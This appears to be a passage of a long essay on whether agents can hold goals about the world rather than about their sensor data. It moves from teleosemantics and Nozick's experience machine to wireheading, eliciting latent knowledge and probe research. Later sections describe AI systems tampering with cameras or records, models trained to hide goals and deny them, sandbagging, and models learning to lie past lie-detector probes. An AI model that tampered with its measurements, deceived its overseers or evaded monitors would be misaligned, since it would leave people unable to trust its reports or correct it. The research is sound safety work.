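Schulte's other conditions help little. Immediacy favors the nearer cause, which is the light. Naturalness would favor the surface if its color were a simpler property than being the brightest patch. Balthazar doubts that it is, because which light a surface absorbs depends on the *differences* between energy levels in its atoms, so its color depends on relations too. Neander's rule does give the right answer here, since the eye detects white surfaces by detecting the brightest patch and not the other way round. But Schulte added the extra conditions because Neander's rule also picked out the potassium. No single rule yet excludes the light without also allowing causes beyond the surface.

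### What would satisfy a desire

The frog's signal describes its surroundings, but a goal has a different role. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes indicative content, which informs the receiver, from imperative content, which gets the receiver to make something happen. Information is symmetric, so a map carries exactly as much information about a city as the city carries about the map. In the essay *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski thinks the map is about the city because someone adjusted the map to fit the city. With a desire, the agent instead changes the world to fit the desire.

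David Papineau proposed that a desire is satisfied by the effect for which natural selection favored it. The desire for food led our ancestors to get food, which helped them survive, so getting food satisfies it. Beliefs get their content from desires. When a hungry person walks to the fridge, the belief behind this action is that there is food in the fridge, because that has to be true for the walk to satisfy the desire. On this account, a meal that only seemed real would leave the desire for food unsatisfied, even if the person never found out.

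Many desires don't fit this pattern. People can want sex without wanting babies, although the babies mattered more for evolution. They can want rain tomorrow, but wanting rain has never produced it. They can also want something nobody has wanted before, such as to dance around a magnolia tree with carrots for horns, and natural selection cannot have favored a new desire for its effects. Papineau can say that such desires are built from concepts that got their content elsewhere, but then he has to explain why the desire for food isn't built the same way.

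The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, that raises a problem for both Papineau and Millikan. The kimu were color-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoyed seeing red so much that they climbed the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happened to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spread. Pietroski says the kimu want to see red and may know nothing about snorf. But seeing red helped them survive only by leading them away from snorf, so Millikan's theory implies that their brain state represents a place with fewer snorf. Millikan accepts this conclusion.

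Pietroski describes the kimu as having an observation-based goal, while Millikan's theory gives them a goal about the world. Pietroski suggests testing this by planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu's predators. The kimu will eagerly walk toward it. Defenders of Millikan reply that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sunrise, but this doesn't explain why the kimu would approach the snorf.

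### Brains in vats and men from swamps

According to all the theories so far, two agents in the same physical state could have thoughts about different things because their histories differ. Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a brain in a vat illustrates this. The brain has spent its entire existence in the vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals it would receive if it had a body and lived among trees. It has experiences that seem to be of trees, but neither it nor anyone it has learned from has ever had contact with one. Putnam argued that its word "tree" therefore does not refer to trees. If the word refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer regularly produces these experiences. For the same reason, its word "vat" does not refer to the vat it is in, so it cannot have the thought that it is a brain in a vat.

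Now suppose someone removed an ordinary person's brain last night and connected it to the same computer. This brain got its concept of trees from real trees, so when it thinks there is a tree ahead, it is thinking about trees and is wrong. Both brains could receive identical signals this morning. If a thought were always about the signals that produced it, the two brains would be thinking about the same thing.

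The thought experiment relies on an intuition about these cases and does not establish which of a concept's past causes determines what the concept is about. Trees caused the ordinary person's tree thoughts by way of signals in the optic nerve, so the distality problem applies to a causal history as well as to a single glance.

Theories that rely on history also have a well-known difficulty with Swampman, a perfect copy of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. He has no evolutionary past, so his thoughts would seem to be about nothing, although he would talk and act like anyone else. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers two readings of the claim that a thought means what something has optimized it to reflect. If the optimization must actually have happened, Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, but his brain would soon start correcting them as he looked around. If thoughts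 only need to be organized as though something had optimized them, his thoughts have meaning from the start. But then gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant would mean something too.

According to Demski, Papineau responds that teleosemantics is a theory about actual minds. An imaginary man therefore does not refute it, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves exactly like water does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. Philosophers still dispute whether anything can have a function without a history. Garson has argued that theories of function that claim to do without history actually rely on it, and Conley's *Functions and History* (2025) is a recent response.

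### Computed from a signal, about something else

The collapse claim moves from "computed from observations" to "about observations", which requires the premise that a state is always about whatever the agent computes it from. None of the theories above includes this premise. The frog's brain works entirely from what its retina sends, and the debate is over which further facts, about evolution, use or learning, make the resulting state about something else.

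The premise that a state is always about its nearest input would rule out a goal about the camera image as well as one about the diamond. The diamond machine's processor works from numbers in memory, which came along a cable from the camera chip. If the premise were true, the machine's goal would be about the last few numbers the processor read. Someone who thinks the goal is about the camera image has already skipped several nearer causes, and needs an answer to the distality problem as much as someone who thinks it is about the diamond.

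None of this proves that any machine's goal is about a diamond. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* offers a new solution to the frog's vertical problem after some thirty years of attempts, and notes that the problem has helped to persuade people that the whole project may fail. In a discussion titled *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan said that no existing informational or teleological theory gives mental states content as precise as people assume they have. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's struggle to allow for experiences that are wrong in the same way every time, because they base a state's content on what it has successfully tracked. Our color experiences may be wrong in this way, since there may be no colors in the world.

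Even a correct theory of content would not let us predict what an agent would do if it could fake the evidence. A toad snaps at a moving strip of cardboard. According to Millikan, the toad's state represents the strip as food and is false, while according to Neander, it represents the strip as small, elongated and moving and is true. The toad snaps whichever theory is right, and to stop, it would need some way to tell cardboard from worms.

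Demski's account at least identifies what goes wrong in tampering. If the diamond machine alters its own estimate to get a higher score, nothing is optimizing that estimate for accuracy, so the estimate is no longer about the diamond. But this gives the machine no reason not to tamper.

A kimu with a pot of red paint could stay in the valley and paint the rocks. If Millikan is right, this would frustrate the kimu's desire to be somewhere safe, but it would keep painting until the snorf arrived. Pietroski would take the painting as evidence that the kimu never had that desire.

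## The experience machine: do people have goals about the world?

People also learn about the world only through their senses, so the collapse claim, if true, should apply to them as much as to the diamond machine. Yet people say they want their friends to actually like them, not just seem to, and Hibbard modeled his agent on his own concern for dogs he couldn't see. If people are right about what they want, at least one kind of physical system can have goals about the world itself.

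### Nozick's machine

The best-known test is the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974). You float in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and while inside, you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In a 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you entered.

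Nozick expects most of us to refuse the machine and concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggests that we want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make. He also asks whether parents would wish their child a happy life in which friends secretly sneer at the child and the child's spouse is secretly unfaithful. A person deceived in this way is happy because they think they are loved, but according to Nozick, they want to actually be loved. Adding a feeling of contact with reality would not help, because the machine could supply that too.

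Nozick also imagines a "result machine" that brings about in the real world whatever you would have brought about yourself. That should satisfy someone who cares only about how the world turns out, but Nozick thinks we would still object to a machine living our lives for us. If so, people have goals about their own actions as well as about the world.

A defender of the collapse claim could say that people who refuse to plug in care only about experience but hate the experience of plugging in, and could say the same of Alice and the perfect simulation. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued something similar, that we refuse because the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. But the distress is short. If it lasts ten minutes and life in the machine lasts 40 years, it has to outweigh the extra pleasure of about two million ten-minute periods. Nobody who cared only about total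 pleasure would refuse for that reason. People can be short-sighted about distress, though, as when they avoid the dentist, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* accepts that this may explain part of the reaction.

### Reversing the choice

Most people surveyed say they would not enter the experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 84% of 79 first-year students given Nozick's original story preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

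In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told students they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% did. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

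The Monaco result is surprising because students who cared only about reality would all have left, and so would most students who cared only about pleasure. De Brigard explains this as status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives an everyday example. Experimenters rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10% swapped, although around half should have received the one they liked less.

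Each of De Brigard's groups had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. With a group that small, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Another philosopher, Basil Smith, objected that wanting to keep the people and places you love is not a bias. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you had ever known. If Putnam was right about the brain in a vat, the word "sister", used by someone who had always lived in the machine, would refer to something in the computer. Wanting to stay with that sister could then be a goal about something outside the person, even though she isn't flesh and blood.

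### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Of about 80 students, 55% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters to well-being.

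The gap between this result and the result for Nozick's story is about 40 percentage points. *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of slides (Weijers 2018), attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions in Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris having already spent half his life in a machine. The last change targets status quo bias most directly. Choosing for a stranger should also weaken the bias, but together the two changes explain only 24 of the 40 points.

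About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by the philosopher Guido Löhr, reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality in Löhr's study failed to imagine the case as described, compared with 39% of non-philosophers.

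However, some answers that researchers count as mistakes are good evidence of world-state goals. The experiments were meant to test hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes. Weijers therefore told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends. An answer such as "I can't because I have responsibilities to others" breaks this kind of instruction. But a person who gives it is turning down a machine that would give them the complete experience of looking after their family, because their real family would not be looked after. Telling people to set such concerns aside excludes the goals most likely to be about the world.

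The two lives Boris can choose between differ in pleasure as well as reality, because life in the machine is much more enjoyable. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online which one Boris should choose. Seventy-three (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

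The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because it did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. But people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers. Even if all eight who chose the machine were indifferent, that suggests about 16 indifferent people in total, which leaves 65 of the 81, or 80%, who preferred reality. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference. The more serious limitation is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality. Someone who cared about reality only slightly would still have chosen it, so the study shows that people value reality but not how much.

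In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) offered 140 Americans a refined version of Nozick's machine, with far more enjoyable experiences than ordinary life, and 58% refused. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could never be reached again. Only 32% of this group refused. Weijers takes this to mean that reality matters less to people than their relationships do. But in both versions the machine offered convincing, improved copies of everyone the person loved, so anyone who cared only about enjoyable experiences should have accepted either version. The simplest explanation for the difference is that many people in the first group refused because they cared about particular real people.

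Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill and saw acceptance rise from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they can take it and still look after their children. The result therefore weakens Nozick's argument less than it might seem to.

These experiments refute the idea that nearly everyone would choose reality no matter what they were offered instead. Many people will give it up for enough pleasure, and the wording of the story changes the answers a great deal. But a substantial share of people in every version except the prison case chose reality, including many who expected to enjoy it less. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the reluctance to status quo bias and aversion to risk, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life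 isn't much like Nozick's tank, because real people control the other characters and a friendship there can be real.

### Levers, electrodes and drugs

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from brain stimulation experiments. In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats send themselves short bursts of current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it repeatedly, and in similar later experiments some went on for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed from exhaustion. The word "wireheading" comes from these experiments.

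People can behave similarly. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself for much of the day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device away from her, then soon demanded it back.

The woman's requests for help count against the view that rats and people only ever wanted a signal in the brain, and that food and family were ways of getting it. If the signal had been her only goal, she would have had no reason to ask anyone to take the device away, unless she thought a break would bring her more of it later. It seems more likely that she also wanted other things, but her urge for the stimulation was stronger. The stimulation may not even have felt good, since it can produce cravings as well as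 pleasure.

Drug use is just as ambiguous. Nozick remarks that some people regard psychoactive drugs as small experience machines, while others see them as a way to reach a deeper reality. The second group may be wrong about what the drugs do, but they want more than an experience.

### How reward can teach a brain to want other things

Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes how a brain could learn from an internal reward signal and still come to want things other than that signal. Byrnes thinks people build their world models during their lifetimes, mainly in the neocortex, while older structures such as the brainstem help calculate reward. He divides the system into an agent that plans to get what it desires and a simple process, which he calls a "little demon", that edits those desires to match the reward.

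The agent can desire only things that its world model has a concept for. When a reward is larger or smaller than expected given the agent's desires, the learning process adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about. For example, a child who bites into candy and gets an unexpected reward comes to want candy. A person can come to want friendship or a sister's happiness in the same way. They then want the thing the concept stands for, not the reward that led them to want it.

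People who learn about the reward signal later do not automatically come to want it. Suppose candy brings 10 units of reward and the child has learned to expect exactly 10. Years later, the same person reads that a brain signal accompanies the taste. The signal predicts the reward just as well as candy does, but the person already expects the reward, so there is no prediction error to correct and the idea of the signal does not become more appealing. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Timing also helps, because credit tends to go to whatever comes shortly before the reward.

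Some credit will still go to the idea of feeling good, so Byrnes expects people to have a weak drive to wirehead (they want more reward, all else being equal) but not a strong one (they care only about reward). A parent may know that an electrode would produce more reward than anything else in their life and still turn it down. They judge the plan by their present desires, as an observation-utility agent would, and they don't want their children to lose a parent.

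This changes once they try it. If the electrode delivers 50 units when the person expected none, the error is large, and the process will make the button very desirable. Similarly, people become addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about it. On Byrnes's account, the current gave Olds and Milner's rats a new desire rather than exposing one they already had. The rat experiment alone cannot show whether he is right, because nobody could explain the electrode to the rats beforehand. People, however, can understand what a drug would do before they take it, and most do not seek it out.

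Byrnes points out that the agent and the editing process together form a system that maximizes reward, even though the agent alone does not. If the process ever made a person's desires match the reward in every possible situation, that person would want the electrode too. People keep their other goals partly because they never try everything. They may also protect those goals. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain switched his preference from chocolate to strawberry ice cream, but he would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children.

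### Judging a plan before or after it changes your mind

Tomasik (2014) discusses what he calls belief-based reward. An animal feels relief when it believes it has escaped a predator, even if nothing it senses has changed. Such an animal could in principle reward itself by changing its beliefs. Tomasik therefore alters Nozick's machine so that it makes you believe you, your family and the whole world are perfectly happy when they are not.

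He thinks most people would refuse because they care about more than their own happiness. In one of his examples, a person gives their own happiness a weight of 1, two children and a brother 0.5 each, a spouse 0.3 and a best friend 0.1. The other five people's weights add up to 1.9. Suppose everyone's happiness is now 5 out of 10. If the person enters the machine, their own happiness rises to 10 and everyone else's falls to 2, but the person believes everyone is at 10.

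| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 5 + 1.9 × 5 | 14.5 |
| Enter, judged by the person's beliefs before entering | 10 + 1.9 × 2 | 13.8 |
| Enter, judged by the person's beliefs after entering | 10 + 1.9 × 10 | 29 |

Like Dewey, Tomasik expects an agent to avoid wireheading if it judges actions by its present standards. The person in the table judges this way and stays out of the machine, but by a small margin. If entering left the other five no worse off, it would score 19.5 even by the person's present beliefs. This fits Weijers's finding that many more people accept the machine when their families have already entered machines of their own.

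Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded. His examples also show that people sometimes tamper with their own evidence in small ways. Nobody can decide to believe they are on a beach while a predator is chasing them, because people have no direct control over their beliefs. But they can join a group they expect to persuade them, or turn to a favorite news source to explain away a troubling fact.

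### What designers can learn from people

If even one person would knowingly give up the experience of having something in order to really have it, the collapse claim is false as a claim about all physical systems. The surveys make it very likely that many people would, although they record only what people say about an imaginary choice. The human case therefore shows that a physical system can have a world-state goal even though everything it knows comes through its senses.

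It does not show that a designer can decide what the goal will be. As Tomasik puts it, even the genes' "goal" of copying themselves is poorly coded in people. Byrnes expects that an AI built like his agent could be powerful, but calls the design "just awful" for safety. Its designers would have trouble telling whether the editing process was working, and the AI would by default try to sabotage that process to protect its existing desires.

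The human case also doesn't show that a goal about the world would survive better tools for tampering. People cannot rewrite their memories or turn up their reward signal just by thinking about it, whereas an AI might be able to edit both. When people get direct access to the signal, through an electrode or a drug, they sometimes neglect their other goals. Even someone who firmly refuses Nozick's machine is protected only by their present beliefs. If somebody else plugged them in while they slept, they would wake up believing that their family was well and would see no reason to leave.

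## The guarded vault: separating what a model knows from what the cameras show

Someone who refuses the experience machine must be able to think about a friend separately from the experience of having one. Similarly, a machine with a goal about a diamond needs an internal representation of the diamond that is separate from the camera image. Nobody writes this representation into a trained neural network, so its designers have to find out whether it exists and where. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes how hard this could be.

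### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI relies on a *predictor*, a network trained to forecast what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. It searches through possible sequences and carries out the one whose forecast looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and the chosen one may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

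To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the network's computation reliably varies with the fact in question, and that the network predicts well because of this. (Demski's version of teleosemantics is similar, since training has adjusted the feature to fit the world.)

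The owners want to know whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, so they add a *reporter* to the network. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. The owners train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell.

### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks but use different variables. The predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The people have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The owners want a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into human terms. But training might produce a *human simulator*, which takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor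 and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a badly taped photograph | The diamond, with the edge of a photograph | No | No |
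| A robber takes it after tampering that no person could notice | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can appear in the training data, because people can't label the fourth correctly. The two reporters therefore get the same score in training. If people mislabel examples, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes, as happened with Demski's bridge labelers. An AI that picks plans by consulting a human simulator still has a reason to fool people.

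Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would produce the direct translator in every case. They propose a method, then try to describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. A counterexample therefore shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

### Labels from the person who tampered

In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observers check only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

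This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer with unlimited patience. Such a reporter would check all 100 flaws and find the one the operator used. It would get all the operator's labels right, because a human operator can use only ideas that people can understand. Later, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about. The reporter would then find no sign of tampering and report that the diamond was safe.

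### A penalty for waiting to see the video

The other proposal uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute that a robber takes the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show afterward. Trainers could therefore penalize a reporter for its own computation and for how much of the predictor's computation it depends on. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator needs the whole predicted video, in case the robber's fake screen later rips and reveals the theft.

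In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may not yet have decided to take it. Consider a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. In training, people's beliefs are correct, so this shortcut never causes an error and may sometimes save time. The penalty would then favor a reporter that answers "yes" even if this robber steals the diamond.

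Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

### Why the reporter matters for goals

With a direct translator, designers could give the AI the goal of making "the diamond is there" true according to the predictor's own variables. This would do for a trained network what Hibbard's specifications did for a learned model. The predictor must have a variable that tracks the diamond rather than its image, and designers must be able to find it. If they attached the goal to a human simulator by mistake, the AI would aim to make people believe that the diamond was safe. Finding the right variable is a case of the pointers problem, but an easier one because diamonds clearly exist.

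Christiano and colleagues hope a solution would help people build a reward they would be happy for a powerful AI to maximize. They think the reporter would need to answer only mundane questions, such as whether people are safe. But even a perfect reward would not guarantee that training produces an AI with the matching goal.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. More precisely, one can infer the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone.

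Let $p$ be the probability that a certain action in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. To estimate $p$, we offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can aim for a run in which at most $k$ of its next $n$ attempts at this action lead to $s'$, or for one in which more than $k$ do. Its first move signals its choice. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of $k$ at which it switches is close to $pn$. If the agent's success rate on every goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, and it can handle goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, the error of the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

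$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a perfect agent and $p = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and at most 0.01 when $n$ is 5,001. An agent that is good only at achieving immediate results may have learned nothing about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered the rules with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

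The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random. It also assumes that the agent observes the complete state, which is the assumption that matters most for the vault. For an agent that sees everything, like the chess program described earlier, there is no difference between the world and what it observes. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about hidden variables.

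*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the full state of the world, and to agents that act at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same. The agent in the proof mostly moves at random, may achieve its goal without finding out, and uses its knowledge only to decide which goal to aim for. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in such a world could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world. So if trainers test an agent only on what the cameras show, the theorem does not guarantee that it keeps track of the diamond.

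Both versions also leave open whether the agent uses a world model when it plans. They recover the model from the agent's behavior, so designers can't use them to work out where in the network to look for a representation of the diamond.

### The first experiments

Researchers usually look inside a network by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether, say, a statement is true.

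*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond, runs code for a protector and a robber, and then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other lines of code rewrite the functions that measure shine and print the list. All three measurements then wrongly indicate a diamond.

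The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake successes and 40% were real ones. A small language model learned to predict the measurements. The task was to tell real successes from fake ones without correct labels for the untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rated a random real success above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5. Four methods beat the simple baselines, but none matched a probe trained on the correct labels.

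The methods did less well on other data. In one set of stories, an AI has to make a profit and sometimes fakes its bank records instead. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the fakes above real profits. The best method for these stories looked for internal signs that the measurements disagreed, which can happen when tampering only partly succeeds. None of the special methods helped much to detect faulty programs that passed all their tests. The experiment used prepared examples of tampering, not an AI that had learned to tamper.

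Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition task, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on "Alice" prompts could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, since the two agree on those prompts. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth when applied to "Bob" prompts.

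The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between untruthful and truthful answers. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. That is an average score of roughly 0.79, compared with 0.53 for following Bob and a best achievable score of 0.87. This resembles a test between the two reporters, in which the probe mostly behaved like the one that follows the truth. But Bob's errors follow simple rules, which are much easier to tell apart from the truth than a careful person's judgment. Training the models on Alice's correct answers had also made it useful for them to represent the truth.

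### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some later tests involve errors that people really make. The questions in TruthfulQA, for example, invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes separated true from false answers to these questions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while methods that used only the model's output probabilities scored 0.44 to 0.64. On ordinary questions, the two approaches did about equally well. So a model can contain information about which answer is correct even when it confidently gives the popular wrong one. However, the probes were trained on correct labels, which the vault's owners don't have for the cases that worry them.

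The best evidence against a human simulator comes from lies that no reader could detect. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations labeled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. Nearly all the falsehoods contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on eight models that separate training had taught to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny having it.

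In one comparison, two models made the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, detecting 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Across the eight models, five scores were between 0.904 and 0.997, two were just above 0.8, and one, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics on purpose, was 0.63. That score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior, which Hollinsworth and colleagues take as a sign that the model had not believed it had the goal until then.

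A probe that imitated a reader of these conversations would have done no better than chance, so these probes must have used something that the model represents internally. But the test included only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed (the probes did not see this reasoning), and lies that a model never spells out may be harder to detect. The probe also worked only about as well as simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying, with a median of 0.908 against 0.913.

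Other work suggests that looking inside a model is not always the best way to find out what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue.

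What a model represents as true can also depend on the role it is playing. One of Hollinsworth's models secretly promoted a fictional company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free service, perhaps because the model doesn't have the goal of promoting the company in that role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its answers but left its internal representation of truth largely unchanged. More intensive character training began to change the representation too, most clearly in the larger model.

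A probe can also learn the wrong concept, just as the machine with the reward button might learn to aim at the finger instead of the apricot. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who state falsehoods. It attributes the differences between the probes mainly to their training data, which determine how well a probe separates lying from things that often accompany it.

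### What a successful probe would show

Suppose a probe always gave the right answer about the diamond, even in cases of tampering that were absent from its training data. This would show that the network contains information about the diamond that differs from its information about the image, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can directly change the internal variable that the probe reads and see whether the network behaves as if the diamond had moved.

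Even then, the network's goal could be about the image. A machine that wants the camera to show a diamond may need to know where the real one is, for instance to decide whether to put up a photograph. Designers would have to find the variables for both the diamond and the image, and see which one determines the machine's choices. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for programming tasks, using separate probes for whether a model represents a solution as correct and whether the model expects a flawed grader to pass it, and tracking both through training.

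Researchers can also check a probe only where they know the answer. The hidden-goal experiment avoided part of this difficulty, because the text alone did not contain the answer. But it concerned a fact about the model, not an object in a room, and the researchers knew the answer from how each model had been trained. Nobody will know the answer when the vault's AI exploits a law of physics that people haven't discovered.

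### Attaching a goal to a probe

Designers have already begun to use probes as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to correct its own factual errors, using rewards from probes that estimated whether each correction was good. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors in the first place and 48 from its corrections, including their effect on the text that followed. The probes had learned to imitate another AI's grades, so they may have copied that AI's mistakes.

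Prasad and colleagues took the reward from probes on a frozen copy of the original model. If the probes had read the model being trained, it might have earned reward by changing its internal states instead of its claims. Training against internal states doesn't always have this result. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty based on a model's internal states suppressed cheating in a number game where the model could peek at a forbidden file, and that the effect carried over to chess.

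Freezing the model that the probe reads doesn't stop a learner from finding text the probe misjudges. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe on the original model to help label training data. They assigned a reward of 2 to a lie the probe missed, 1 to a true answer and −1 to a lie the probe caught. If the probe catches a fraction $t$ of lies, the average lie earns $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$, which is less than the reward for a true answer when $t$ is above one third. But a model that finds a kind of lie the probe always misses can earn 2 every time.

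When the models learned by trying out their own answers, some ended up lying more than 85% of the time without being caught. They became honest if the probe caught enough lies, or if a strong penalty kept them close to the original model. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, because they had less opportunity to learn what the probe missed. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), some simple probes became easy to evade as the model's responses grew longer.

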